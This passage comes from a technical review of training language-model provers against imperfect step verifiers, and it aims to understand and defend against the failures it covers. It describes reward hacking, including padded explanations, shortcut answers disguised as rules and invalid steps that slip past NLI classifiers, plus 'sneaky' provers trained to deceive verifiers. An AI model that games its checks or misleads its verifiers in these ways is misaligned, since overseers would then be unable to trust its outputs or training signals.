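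Pham and colleagues had more success by changing which sentences could earn a reward. A sentence gets no credit if at least half of its words are in passages copied word for word, if the question alone supports it, or if the checker gives it a support score $p$ of 0.5 or less. Otherwise its credit is

$$1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5},$$

so a score of 0.7 earns 0.49 and a score of 0.9 earns 0.85. The training algorithm compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence no longer benefits from being in a good answer.

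They tested this method on four models and five sets of questions. Among sentences the models wrote themselves, the share that was unsupported fell by a median of 38%, and the number that were supported rose by a median of 46%. These figures come from evaluators that were not used in training. Human annotators confirmed a smaller improvement for one model, whose share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

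A step verifier could use the same checks. The test for empty sentences is a form of premise ablation, used here as part of the reward. The copying test compares strings, so a close paraphrase of a premise would still get credit.

Other researchers have applied entailment rewards to reasoning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and has a language model judge whether the evidence entails each one. The total reward is the average of these judgments plus a reward for a correct answer. This is close to rewarding proof steps, except that the judge checks each sentence against the evidence rather than the earlier steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that rewarding only final answers made small models' reasoning less faithful to the source text, even when the answers were correct. Adding rewards for individual steps reduced the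 problem, though the evaluation relied partly on language-model judges.

### A proof cannot simply say less

A summarizer can nearly always pass an entailment classifier by writing an accurate summary, because it can leave out any doubtful detail. This probably helps explain why so much of the improvement that Roit and colleagues measured was real.

A prover has less freedom than a summarizer because its last conclusion must be the target claim. In the earlier example, most of the nurses are union members and most union members voted to strike. A summarizer could safely write that many union members voted to strike, but a prover has to conclude that most of the nurses did, which does not follow. Making the earlier steps vaguer only leaves more for the last step to establish. If a target claim does not follow from the given facts, every proof that uses only those facts contains at least one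 invalid step, so it passes in full only if the classifier accepts an invalid step.

The fixed target also rules out some of the tricks described above, such as writing nothing, listing irrelevant facts or ending with a copied premise. With fewer easy ways to gain reward, the prover has a stronger incentive to word invalid steps so that the verifier accepts them.

A developer can restore an honest option by letting the prover decline to prove a claim, but must choose the reward for declining carefully. Suppose a passing proof earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and 40% of the prover's invalid proofs pass. An invalid proof then earns 0.4 on average. If declining earns 0.3, the prover does better by attempting claims it cannot prove. If declining earns 0.5, it does better to decline those claims, but it will also decline provable ones when its chance of passing is below one half.

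## Training a prover against the verifier

A developer can use a verifier's scores without training anything, by having the prover write several candidate steps and keeping one that passes. In *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), an NLI classifier compares each sentence of a possible answer with the retrieved evidence, and a search program uses the scores to decide which answers to develop further, without changing the model that writes them. Training on the scores also changes what the prover writes next, so the steps that reach the verifier increasingly depend on the verifier's mistakes.

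### Selecting steps

Suppose 30% of a prover's candidate steps are valid, and the verifier passes 90% of valid steps and 20% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 270 valid and 140 invalid steps pass, so 66% of the accepted steps are valid. If the program keeps any candidate that passes, generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes, from 41% with one candidate to 88% with four, but doesn't change the percentage of accepted steps that are valid.

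Keeping the highest-scoring candidate is riskier. Suppose one candidate in 100 is an invalid step that the verifier scores above every valid step. This method would then keep such a step about 5% of the time with five candidates and 63% of the time with 100.

### The ideal result of training

Now suppose the developer trains the prover with a reward of 1 for a step that passes and 0 for one that fails. As in the summarization experiments, a KL penalty discourages the prover from moving far from its starting point. Let $a(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting prover writes step $y$ for prompt $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability after training, and let $v$ be the reward. Training tries to maximize

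$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[v(x,y)] - \beta\, E_\pi\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{a(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the solution. Since $v = \beta \ln e^{v/\beta}$, the two terms combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, E_\pi\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{a(y \mid x)\, e^{v(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

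This is highest when $\pi$ is proportional to the denominator, so the best possible prover is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{a(y \mid x)\, e^{v(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a given prompt, every passing step gets the same boost, $e^{1/\beta}$, whether it is valid or not. The ratio of valid to invalid steps among those that pass therefore stays exactly where it started.

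The table applies the formula to the example above, assuming that every prompt has the same mix of steps.

| Penalty | Steps that pass | Steps that are valid | Invalid steps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 84% | 56% | 65% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 99% | 65% | 97% |
| $\beta$ close to 0 | 100% | 66% | 100% |

Training against an imperfect verifier more than doubles the share of valid steps. It reaches the same 66% as selection, and the prover no longer has to write extra candidates. The verifier accepts the same kinds of mistakes as before, but its false-acceptance rate (last column) rises from 20% to 97% because the prover has stopped writing the invalid steps that the verifier can catch, as the summarizer did with its errors.

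### Why real training departs from the ideal

The reassuring result requires a reward with only two values. If the reward is the raw score $v$ instead, the boost is $e^{v/\beta}$, which varies from step to step. For example, if an invalid step scores 0.98, a valid one scores 0.90, and $\beta = 0.02$, training multiplies the odds of the invalid step relative to the valid one by $e^4$, or about 55. Even if the starting prover wrote the valid step 50 times as often, the ideal trained prover would write the invalid one slightly more often. Basing the reward only on whether the score exceeds a threshold removes this effect.

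The result also assumes that the prover can reach the ideal probabilities, which a real network usually can't. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One imperfect model passes 93% of the time and keeps the three passing outputs close to their original proportions. Another passes 98% of the time but writes the same output 88% of the time. From the figures given, the repetitive model has the higher value of $J$ whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.06. Training with a weak penalty therefore tends to concentrate on a few passing outputs, and with no penalty, nothing in the objective favors variety. If the favored outputs are invalid steps that pass, most of the prover's steps can become invalid.

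Chance plays a part in which pattern wins, because a training algorithm can reinforce only what the prover has already written. A passing pattern that appears early becomes more common, appears in more samples and gets reinforced again. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze this feedback for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. They divide outputs into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to make that group's log-probability rise fastest. If $q$ is the share of accepted outputs that are errors, that share grows whenever

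$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if a change that favors correct outputs over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, a prover might learn to connect its premises through a shared term. This distinguishes many valid steps from failing ones, but invalid steps such as the one about the virus and the toxin do it too, and they may be easier to write. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so accepted errors can grow faster as they become more common. If the first term is negative enough, the share of errors falls and training does better than a filter. In the summarization result of Roit and colleagues, support rose almost as much as acceptance, which fits this case.

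In simulations by Moya and colleagues, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted outputs were errors at the start. When the share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model had first learned from equal numbers of correct examples and wrong ones that the verifier would accept. If training had only filtered out rejected answers, about half of the accepted answers would have been correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, and only 2.2% were correct. The planted hint made the error unusually easy to find, but the result shows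 how far training can depart from pure filtering.

A developer could not have detected this from the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, outputs, verdicts and weights would look the same whether the accepted answers were all correct or mostly wrong, because correctness affects none of them. A KL penalty can't guarantee a solution, because it adds no information about correctness. Auditing some accepted answers and adjusting each update to make the audited errors rarer did help. After training, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% were correct when they audited a random quarter.

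### Target claims that no valid step can reach

The ideal formula preserves the ratio of valid to invalid passing steps for each prompt, but not across prompts. Suppose half of the target claims are provable. For these, 40% of the prover's attempts are valid and pass, and 4% are invalid and pass. For the unprovable claims, 10% of attempts pass, all of them invalid. Before training, 74% of all passing attempts are valid (40 out of 54). After training with a very weak penalty, nearly every attempt passes for both kinds of claim. About 91% are valid for provable claims and none for unprovable ones, so the overall share falls to 45%.

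Claims that are provable but too hard for the prover have a similar effect. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems, using only the scores of learned step verifiers as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. The researchers attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style. Such a small model rarely solves these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. Easier problems might have produced a better result with the same verifiers.

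Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied shortcuts on logic puzzles of graded difficulty. Each puzzle describes several trains, says which go east, and asks for a general rule, such as that trains with a red car go east. A loose verifier checks only whether the answer assigns the right direction to each train. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The strict verifier changes all the names and checks whether the answer still works. A real rule survives the change, but a list doesn't. (Invented names serve a similar purpose in premise ablation.)

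The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one against each verifier. With the loose verifier, the loose and strict scores rose together until about step 250, so a developer who stopped at step 200 would have seen no sign of a problem. The loose score then kept climbing while the strict score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

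They also looked for the same shortcut in finished models, most of them released in 2025. Across all the models, the shortcut appeared 40 times in the easier half of the puzzles and 458 times in the harder half. This fits the idea that models turn to shortcuts when they can't solve a puzzle honestly.

### Training with an exact measure of quality

Many studies judge a trained model by its final answers, which are weak evidence of the quality of its reasons. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can measure that quality exactly. The model receives a set of access rules, a request to use a software tool, and the decision to allow or block the request, then explains the decision in two to four sentences.

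Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, their level of authentication and whether the message contains personal data. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check whether a set of features settles the decision regardless of the other features' values. If it does, and no feature can be dropped, the set is a minimal sufficient reason.

The exact reward compares the features that an explanation cites with these minimal reasons. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The reward is the F1 score of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

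The researchers then made seven flawed versions of this verifier and trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, against each for 150 steps. The exact verifier also scored every explanation, but its scores did not affect training in these runs. The model's true quality was 0.731 before training. The table gives its true quality after training on 96 cases governed by rules not used in training. Where there were two runs, the table gives both figures.

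| Verifier used as reward | What it checks or gets wrong | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | No errors | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Whether a minimal reason is covered, ignoring extra features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Noise | Misreads whether each feature is cited 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
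| Old rules | Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Uses a language model to list the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency reward produced the clearest hacking. In the first run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The exact reward gave 0.871 on average. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. One late explanation cited eight features, of which only three were relevant. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier gave it 1.00.

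The recall-only reward led to padding, as did the recall-based reward for critiques in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Explanations did not get longer, so a developer monitoring word counts would have missed the padding.

The outcome-only verifier failed in another way. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same reward. The training algorithm learns from reward differences within a group, and 137 of the 150 training steps had none. An entailment verifier could have the same problem once nearly all of a prover's reasoning steps pass, even if many of them are invalid.

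Neither the language-model judge nor the old rules did measurable harm. Their scores were inaccurate but mostly in the right order, and the algorithm uses mainly the order. But only one run used the judge, and the judge listed features for a fixed formula to score rather than rating the explanation itself, which is a narrower job than judging whether a step is valid.

### Auditing the verifier before training

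Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training. They wrote test explanations whose true quality they knew, including faithful, partial and padded ones and some that cited only irrelevant features. From the verifier's scores they calculated two numbers:

- Selection error is the probability that the verifier scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counting as half.
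- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. Verifiers with a positive gap are optimistic, and those with a negative gap are pessimistic.

For a step verifier, with labels $y$ of 1 for valid steps and 0 for invalid ones, selection error is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve, and the signed gap is $E[v-y]$, the average reward minus the share of valid steps. A developer can calculate both from a few hundred labelled steps. The test should compare steps written for the same target claim, as the training algorithm does, and should include steps that use padding, swapped roles and the other known shortcuts.

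Across 13 runs, the loss of quality relative to the exact reward roughly followed

$$\text{damage} \approx k \, s \, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the rewards within a group differed. A short trial run is enough to estimate $u$. The constant $k$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.21. The actual damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only verifier, the formula predicted only about half the damage.

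Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one if one of the two is unavoidable. Their table only partly supports this. The noisy verifier, which was pessimistic, had a selection error of 0.192, close to that of the optimistic sufficiency verifier, and the models trained against it ended up almost as bad. Optimism looks worse only once we account for the fact that the sufficiency runs changed the model on just over half of their steps. A better argument for pessimism is that the developer can see something is wrong. In the runs with 15% noise, the verifier's own score ended between 0.35 and 0.52, whereas the sufficiency score suggested that training had succeeded.

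The sign of the gap also depends on which explanations are tested. The language-model judge underrated the test explanations but overrated the starting model's own, scoring them at 0.884 when their true quality was 0.731. The researchers had informally expected hacking based on that second comparison. An audit should therefore include some of the prover's own steps, and further checks are still needed as the prover changes.

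### What did not replicate

The researchers repeated the experiment with a second implementation, two models and several technical settings. The sufficiency reward reduced true quality in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The recall-only reward again caused padding and did more damage than the sufficiency reward. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger constant.

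The amount of damage did not replicate, falling from 0.218 in the original experiment to between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable weights and the numerical precision, but none accounted for the difference. The constants in the formula also changed, so a developer can use the audit to rank verifiers but not to predict how much quality a run will lose.

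The researchers also trained models on nine real access policies and tested them on five others, with no clear result. The task was so easy that even the exact reward provided no signal on 85 of the 150 steps. The padding model from the original experiment still cited nearly every feature when tested on real policies. Yet it had the highest average F1 of the models compared, so that score alone did not reveal the padding. Citing everything lowers F1 only slightly when many features matter.

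### How far the result applies to entailment

The sufficiency verifier is close to an ideal entailment judge. It checks whether the stated reasons determine the decision, much as a step verifier checks whether the premises establish the conclusion. Adding an irrelevant feature to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, just as adding a premise to a strictly valid step leaves it valid. The experiment therefore shows that a prover can learn to pad its steps even when it is trained against a verifier that judges sufficiency perfectly.

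It does not show a prover learning to write invalid steps. The padded explanation about the eight features gives enough grounds for the decision, along with five irrelevant ones. An NLI classifier would also make mistakes about sufficiency, and these could allow a worse kind of hacking. The task also differs in that the conclusion is given, there is no chain of steps, and the program that scores an explanation checks only which features it mentions, so an explanation could mention the right features but connect them with bad logic. The experiments on digits and trains look less like entailment, but they are better evidence about a prover that learns to exploit false acceptances.

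### Weak and strong verifiers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared two verifiers on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. The verifier, a language model, decided which criteria each answer met. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to answer the questions, and its reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models that were not used in training served as a reference panel.

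Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of both. The researchers then measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier.

| Verifier | Medical: new credits rejected | Science: new credits rejected |
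|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Most of the model's apparent improvement late in training with the weak verifier therefore came from credit the verifier gave wrongly. On a separate medical benchmark, that model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training.

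The verifiers made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: they gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it left the required content unstated, or when it was only on the right topic. An entailment classifier makes comparable mistakes when it accepts a conclusion with one unsupported part, fills in a missing premise or relies on shared words. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both verifiers. The model exploited existing weaknesses more often but did not find new kinds, so an audit test built before training may already cover the weaknesses that matter.

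The panel's three members are language models and can be wrong. But the panel counted a credit as false only if all three rejected it, so the true rates of false credit may be higher.

Judges who used the rubric preferred answers from the model trained with the more accurate verifier, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Step verifiers have a similar limit, because a validity score doesn't measure whether a step is useful.

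Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This measure followed the panel's scores closely in all four main runs and peaked within 100 training steps of them. The finding is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that a training record can't guarantee detection, because that proof covers every possible pattern of errors, including patterns for which this sign would fail.

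### Whether stronger provers exploit more

In the rubric experiments, increasing the prover's size alone did not lead it to find more gaps in the same verifier, although a common worry is that more capable provers will. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

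On the train puzzles, the strongest model rarely used shortcuts. Of the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 solved 50% and used one shortcut. GPT-5 Mini, at its highest reasoning effort, solved 44% and used 59 shortcuts, while GPT-5 Nano solved 3% and used 184. GPT-5 failed on about 125 puzzles without using a list, so its greater ability to solve them can't fully explain why it used so few shortcuts. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, and differences in training may matter more than size.

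More optimization and more search increased shortcuts. Across all 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 Mini used none at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort. The 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 used none, but Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, used 13. Helff and colleagues also found that GPT-5 had once disguised a list of particular cars as a general rule, which changing the names exposed. A subtler shortcut that still passed after the change would have counted as a correct answer, so these figures don't rule out that stronger models also exploit gaps in the strict verifier.

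Arunkumar and colleagues found mixed evidence that a model needs some competence before it can exploit a verifier. Longer initial training of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, raised the damage done by the sufficiency reward from 0.017 to 0.087. But that increase is less than two standard errors, and similar extra training made no clear difference for Qwen3-4B.

These results are consistent with both views. Provers learned useful things from verifiers with many errors when the errors left the ranking mostly intact or when the provers could find honest solutions. Arunkumar and colleagues review earlier work with similar results, in which random error rates of 10% or more were sometimes tolerable and systematic errors caused anything from a delay to collapse. NLI classifiers mostly make systematic errors, such as accepting copied clauses, so studies of random noise probably understate the risk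 of using them.

### The experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment seems to have trained a prover on entailment-tree steps with an NLI classifier's score as the reward. *RLET* (2022) applies reinforcement learning to entailment trees, but it rewards a step when its premises match those in the human-written tree. *SEER* (2024) bases its reward on the structure of the tree. Neither reward uses a classifier, so the prover has no classifier errors to exploit.

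*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* comes closest to training a prover against a step verifier. A small classifier called HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against a source text. If the final answer is correct, each supported sentence adds 1 to the reward and each unsupported one subtracts 1. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average answer accuracy on five sets of questions rose from 45% to 62%, and the share of answers faithful to the text rose from 66% to 80%. Rewarding only outcomes gave 39% accuracy and 77% faithfulness. The researchers had to add a penalty for sentences that contribute no information, because the step reward was prone to hacking. But the classifier only compares sentences with the source and doesn't judge whether one step follows from others.

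A direct test needs a reliable label for every step. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, describe a system, PROOF-R1, that provides one for logic problems stated both in words and in formal notation. Each step names its premises, its conclusion and a rule of logic. A solver accepts the step if the premises contradict the denial of the conclusion. Later steps can't use a conclusion that failed, and a correct answer earns credit only for the steps it depends on. The same kind of solver could measure what a prover learns from an entailment classifier:

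1. Choose logic problems with formal premises, and add science problems in the style of EntailmentBank so that the results also cover natural text. The prover writes its steps in ordinary sentences. A separate model that takes no part in training translates the logic steps for the solver, and people check a sample of the translations. Experts label samples of the science steps.
2. Train copies of one prover on the logic problems with four rewards: the solver's verdict, the classifier's verdict at a fixed threshold, the classifier's raw score, and the solver's verdict with random errors at the same rates as the classifier's. On the science problems, use only the two classifier rewards.
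3. Keep the classifier fixed throughout. (In a prover-verifier game, it would be retrained as the prover changed.)
4. Include provable and unprovable target claims, let the prover decline, and report the two kinds of claim separately.
5. At regular intervals, compare the accepted steps with those that the starting prover wrote for the same claims. To distinguish 66% valid from 50% with the usual 80% chance of success, the test needs about 145 accepted steps from each prover.
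6. Repeat the runs with different random seeds, penalties and prover sizes.

If training acts only as a filter, the share of valid steps among those that pass will stay the same for each claim. A higher share would mean that the prover had learned more about validity than the classifier could check. A lower share would mean reward hacking. If the copy of the prover trained with random errors kept writing valid steps while the copy trained on the classifier's verdicts did not, the pattern of the classifier's errors would be the cause, since both verifiers started with the same error rates.

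## Retraining the verifier on invalid steps the prover finds

When a prover learns to exploit a verifier, its invalid steps become useful training data. The developer can retrain the verifier on them and then train the prover again. One round has five stages:

1. Train the prover against the current verifier, or have it search for high-scoring proofs.
2. Sample some of the steps that pass.
3. Have a stronger judge label them. The judge can be a group of experts, a larger language model or, for formal problems, a solver.
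4. Add the invalid steps to the training data, along with valid steps that resemble them.
5. Retrain the verifier.

The edited steps that Yang and colleagues made for NLProofS are cheaper, but they contain only the mistakes the researchers thought of.

### What the labels cost

Suppose 2% of the steps that pass are invalid. To find 100 invalid steps, the judge has to label about 100/0.02 = 5,000 passing steps. That takes 139 hours at 100 seconds per step, the speed of the researchers who checked MiniCheck's data. The number of labels needed rises as the verifier improves. If only 0.5% of passing steps are invalid, finding 100 takes 20,000 labels.

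A language model can label the steps more cheaply, but small error rates matter when invalid steps are so rare. Suppose the model flags 90% of invalid steps and wrongly flags 2% of valid ones. Out of 5,000 steps, it flags 90 of the 100 invalid ones and 98 of the 4,900 valid ones. More than half of the flagged steps are valid, and training on these labels would teach the verifier to reject valid reasoning. People can remove these errors by checking only the 188 flagged steps, but they will not see the 10 invalid steps that the model missed.

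Another way to save labels is to sample from proofs of claims that the given facts don't support. Each of these proofs has at least one invalid step, so with four steps per proof, labeling all 400 steps in 100 passing proofs yields at least 100 invalid steps. The developer can create unsupported claims by deleting a necessary fact from a problem, though someone has to check that the claim no longer follows. The developer still needs a random sample of passing steps to estimate how often the verifier is wrong in general, because steps from unsupported claims don't show this.

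### Why invalid steps need valid counterparts

Suppose the prover has learned that conclusions containing "at least some" usually pass. The judge finds 100 invalid steps like this one: forty patients took the new drug, and the drug is a tablet, so the drug helped at least some of the patients. If the developer adds only these steps to the training data, "at least some" becomes an almost perfect sign of an invalid step. The verifier can fit the new data by rejecting any step that contains the phrase, without comparing the conclusion with the premises. It will then reject valid steps that use the phrase, and the prover can get invalid steps past it again by writing "one or more" instead.

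A valid counterpart keeps the conclusion and changes a premise: forty patients took the new drug, and it cured thirty of them, so the drug helped at least some of the patients. The phrase now appears equally often in valid and invalid steps, so the verifier has to use the premises. The developer can also collect valid steps in which the prover used the same phrase unprompted, then use a conclusion-only classifier to check the new data for remaining cues.

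### One round with GPT-4 as the judge

Weir and colleagues ran one such round for TREEWISE, their proof-search program. Given a target claim, TREEWISE has a language model propose about 40 sets of premises. Classifiers discard the sets that don't support the claim, and the program repeats the process for each remaining premise until it reaches facts stated in a source such as Wikipedia.

The researchers took proposed steps from the program's searches and had GPT-4 judge them with the same rubric as the human annotators. This produced 24,000 judgments each for science questions and HotpotQA. They then fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier from an earlier proof-search program on each set. The table shows the results, as percentages, on the steps that people had labelled.

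| Verifier | Science: precision / recall | Science: F0.5 | HotpotQA: precision / recall | HotpotQA: F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa before | 33 / 76 | 37 | 32 / 95 | 36 |
| GPT-4, rubric without examples | 59 / 57 | 58 | 47 / 60 | 49 |
| RoBERTa after | 68 / 57 | 66 | 56 / 56 | 56 |

If 27% of the steps in each domain are valid, the false-acceptance rate fell from about 57% to 10% on science questions and from 75% to 16% on HotpotQA. But false rejections rose sharply, especially on HotpotQA, where the classifier rejected 44% of valid steps, up from 5%. On BaRDa, the older and more lenient test, training on GPT-4's judgments did not improve F0.5, which stayed at 72 as precision rose from 68% to 83% and recall fell from 95% to 47%.

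A student can outscore its teacher, as RoBERTa did here, because the teacher's random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of labels. But the student learns the mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently. GPT-4's ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.61 for science and 0.44 for HotpotQA.

The new classifiers also helped TREEWISE answer questions. On 340 questions from EntailmentBank, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 79.2% with a curated set of facts, and from 69.0% to 73.2% with Wikipedia. On 419 HotpotQA questions, it rose from 46.1% to 51.3%. The largest gain is only about 22 questions, so each result is uncertain, though accuracy rose in all three tests. The researchers had also replaced a prompted ChatGPT judge with a version fine-tuned on GPT-4's labels, so RoBERTa was not responsible for the whole improvement.

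Proof quality rose too, from 71.6 to 75.2 on the EntailmentBank questions with curated facts. This is weaker evidence, because GPT-4 both taught the classifiers and scored the proofs, using the same rubric for both. A step containing an error that GPT-4 overlooks would pass the classifier and then get a good quality score. The experiment also stopped after one round, and the model that proposed the steps never trained against the new classifiers.

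### Three rounds with human attackers

People can also act as the prover, as they did when Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected the ANLI dataset for *Adversarial NLI*. A crowd worker received a short passage and a label, and tried to write a conclusion that fitted the label but that the current classifier would get wrong. The worker saw the classifier's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. An example that fooled the classifier could enter the test set only after at least two other people confirmed its label.

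The first target was BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The researchers then trained several RoBERTa classifiers on more data, including the first round's examples, and used those classifiers as the target for the second round. For the third round, they added the second round's examples to the training data and included passages from news, fiction and other sources.

The classifiers became harder to fool at first. Workers fooled them with 18% of their conclusions in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third (7% on Wikipedia passages alone). In the second round, a worker took about six minutes to fool the classifier, whereas labelling steps that pass takes 83 minutes for each invalid step found if 2% are invalid. But the workers' tricks may differ from the mistakes a prover would make.

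BERT is the best classifier for checking whether training on one round helps with the next, because it was not the target after the first round. The table gives its accuracy on each round's test. Guessing would score 33%. The first score is zero because that test contains only examples this classifier got wrong.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
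| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Adding the second or third round's examples to BERT's training data raised its accuracy on that round's test by about 13 points, but adding a round's examples raised accuracy on the next round's test by only about 4. Most of what BERT learned was therefore specific to the kinds of examples it had seen. Its accuracy on SNLI and MNLI fell by about a point or less, so the new data did little harm on ordinary pairs.

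RoBERTa, the target in the last two rounds, scored 48.9% and 44.4% on those rounds after training on all the data. It did no better than BERT on them, although it scored far higher than BERT on the first round's test. Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses in RoBERTa that more examples alone could not fix.

The new examples also had cues in their conclusions. A RoBERTa classifier that saw only the conclusions scored 46.3% and 42.8% on the last two rounds, almost as high as the full classifier, which also saw the premises. The researchers attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the tests. Even if they are right, the full classifier's gains on those rounds are weak evidence that it had learned to use the premises better.

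In separate tests, training on ANLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62% to 81% but hardly changed its scores on negation and word overlap. This is probably because more than 30% of the examples in ANLI's first two rounds involved numbers or quantities. The loop repairs the weaknesses that attackers use most, so a developer should keep testing for the others.

### Training a prover to deceive

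A prover can also learn to mislead a verifier with invalid arguments. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game in which a prover sends a message to a verifier, which must then answer a yes-or-no question. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, and the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The prover therefore has an incentive to help the verifier when the correct answer is yes and to mislead it when the correct answer is no.

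The outcome of the game depends on whether the verifier or the prover chooses its strategy first. The researchers proved that if the verifier chooses first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can, then at every equilibrium a prover can convince the verifier of every true "yes" and no false one. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier could use any information to detect a "no". A developer should therefore prepare the verifier for how a prover will respond to it, not only for the steps a prover has already written.

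In one experiment, a verifier had to decide whether a plus sign hidden in a small image was a particular color. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover could tell it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and continued to train the prover. The verifier still rejected every false claim, while another verifier, trained with a prover that always helped, rejected none. Anil and colleagues recommend this test because a verifier can be accurate during training just by recognizing a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims.

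Kirchner and colleagues extended the game to school mathematics. A single language model played two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing it with incorrect ones. A much smaller verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. At the start of each round, the researchers reset both models to their original weights, so only the verifier's training data changed between rounds. The data mixed solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each prover.

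The researchers tested the verifiers by training new provers only to be sneaky, using three different rewards. These provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4. A still smaller verifier made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

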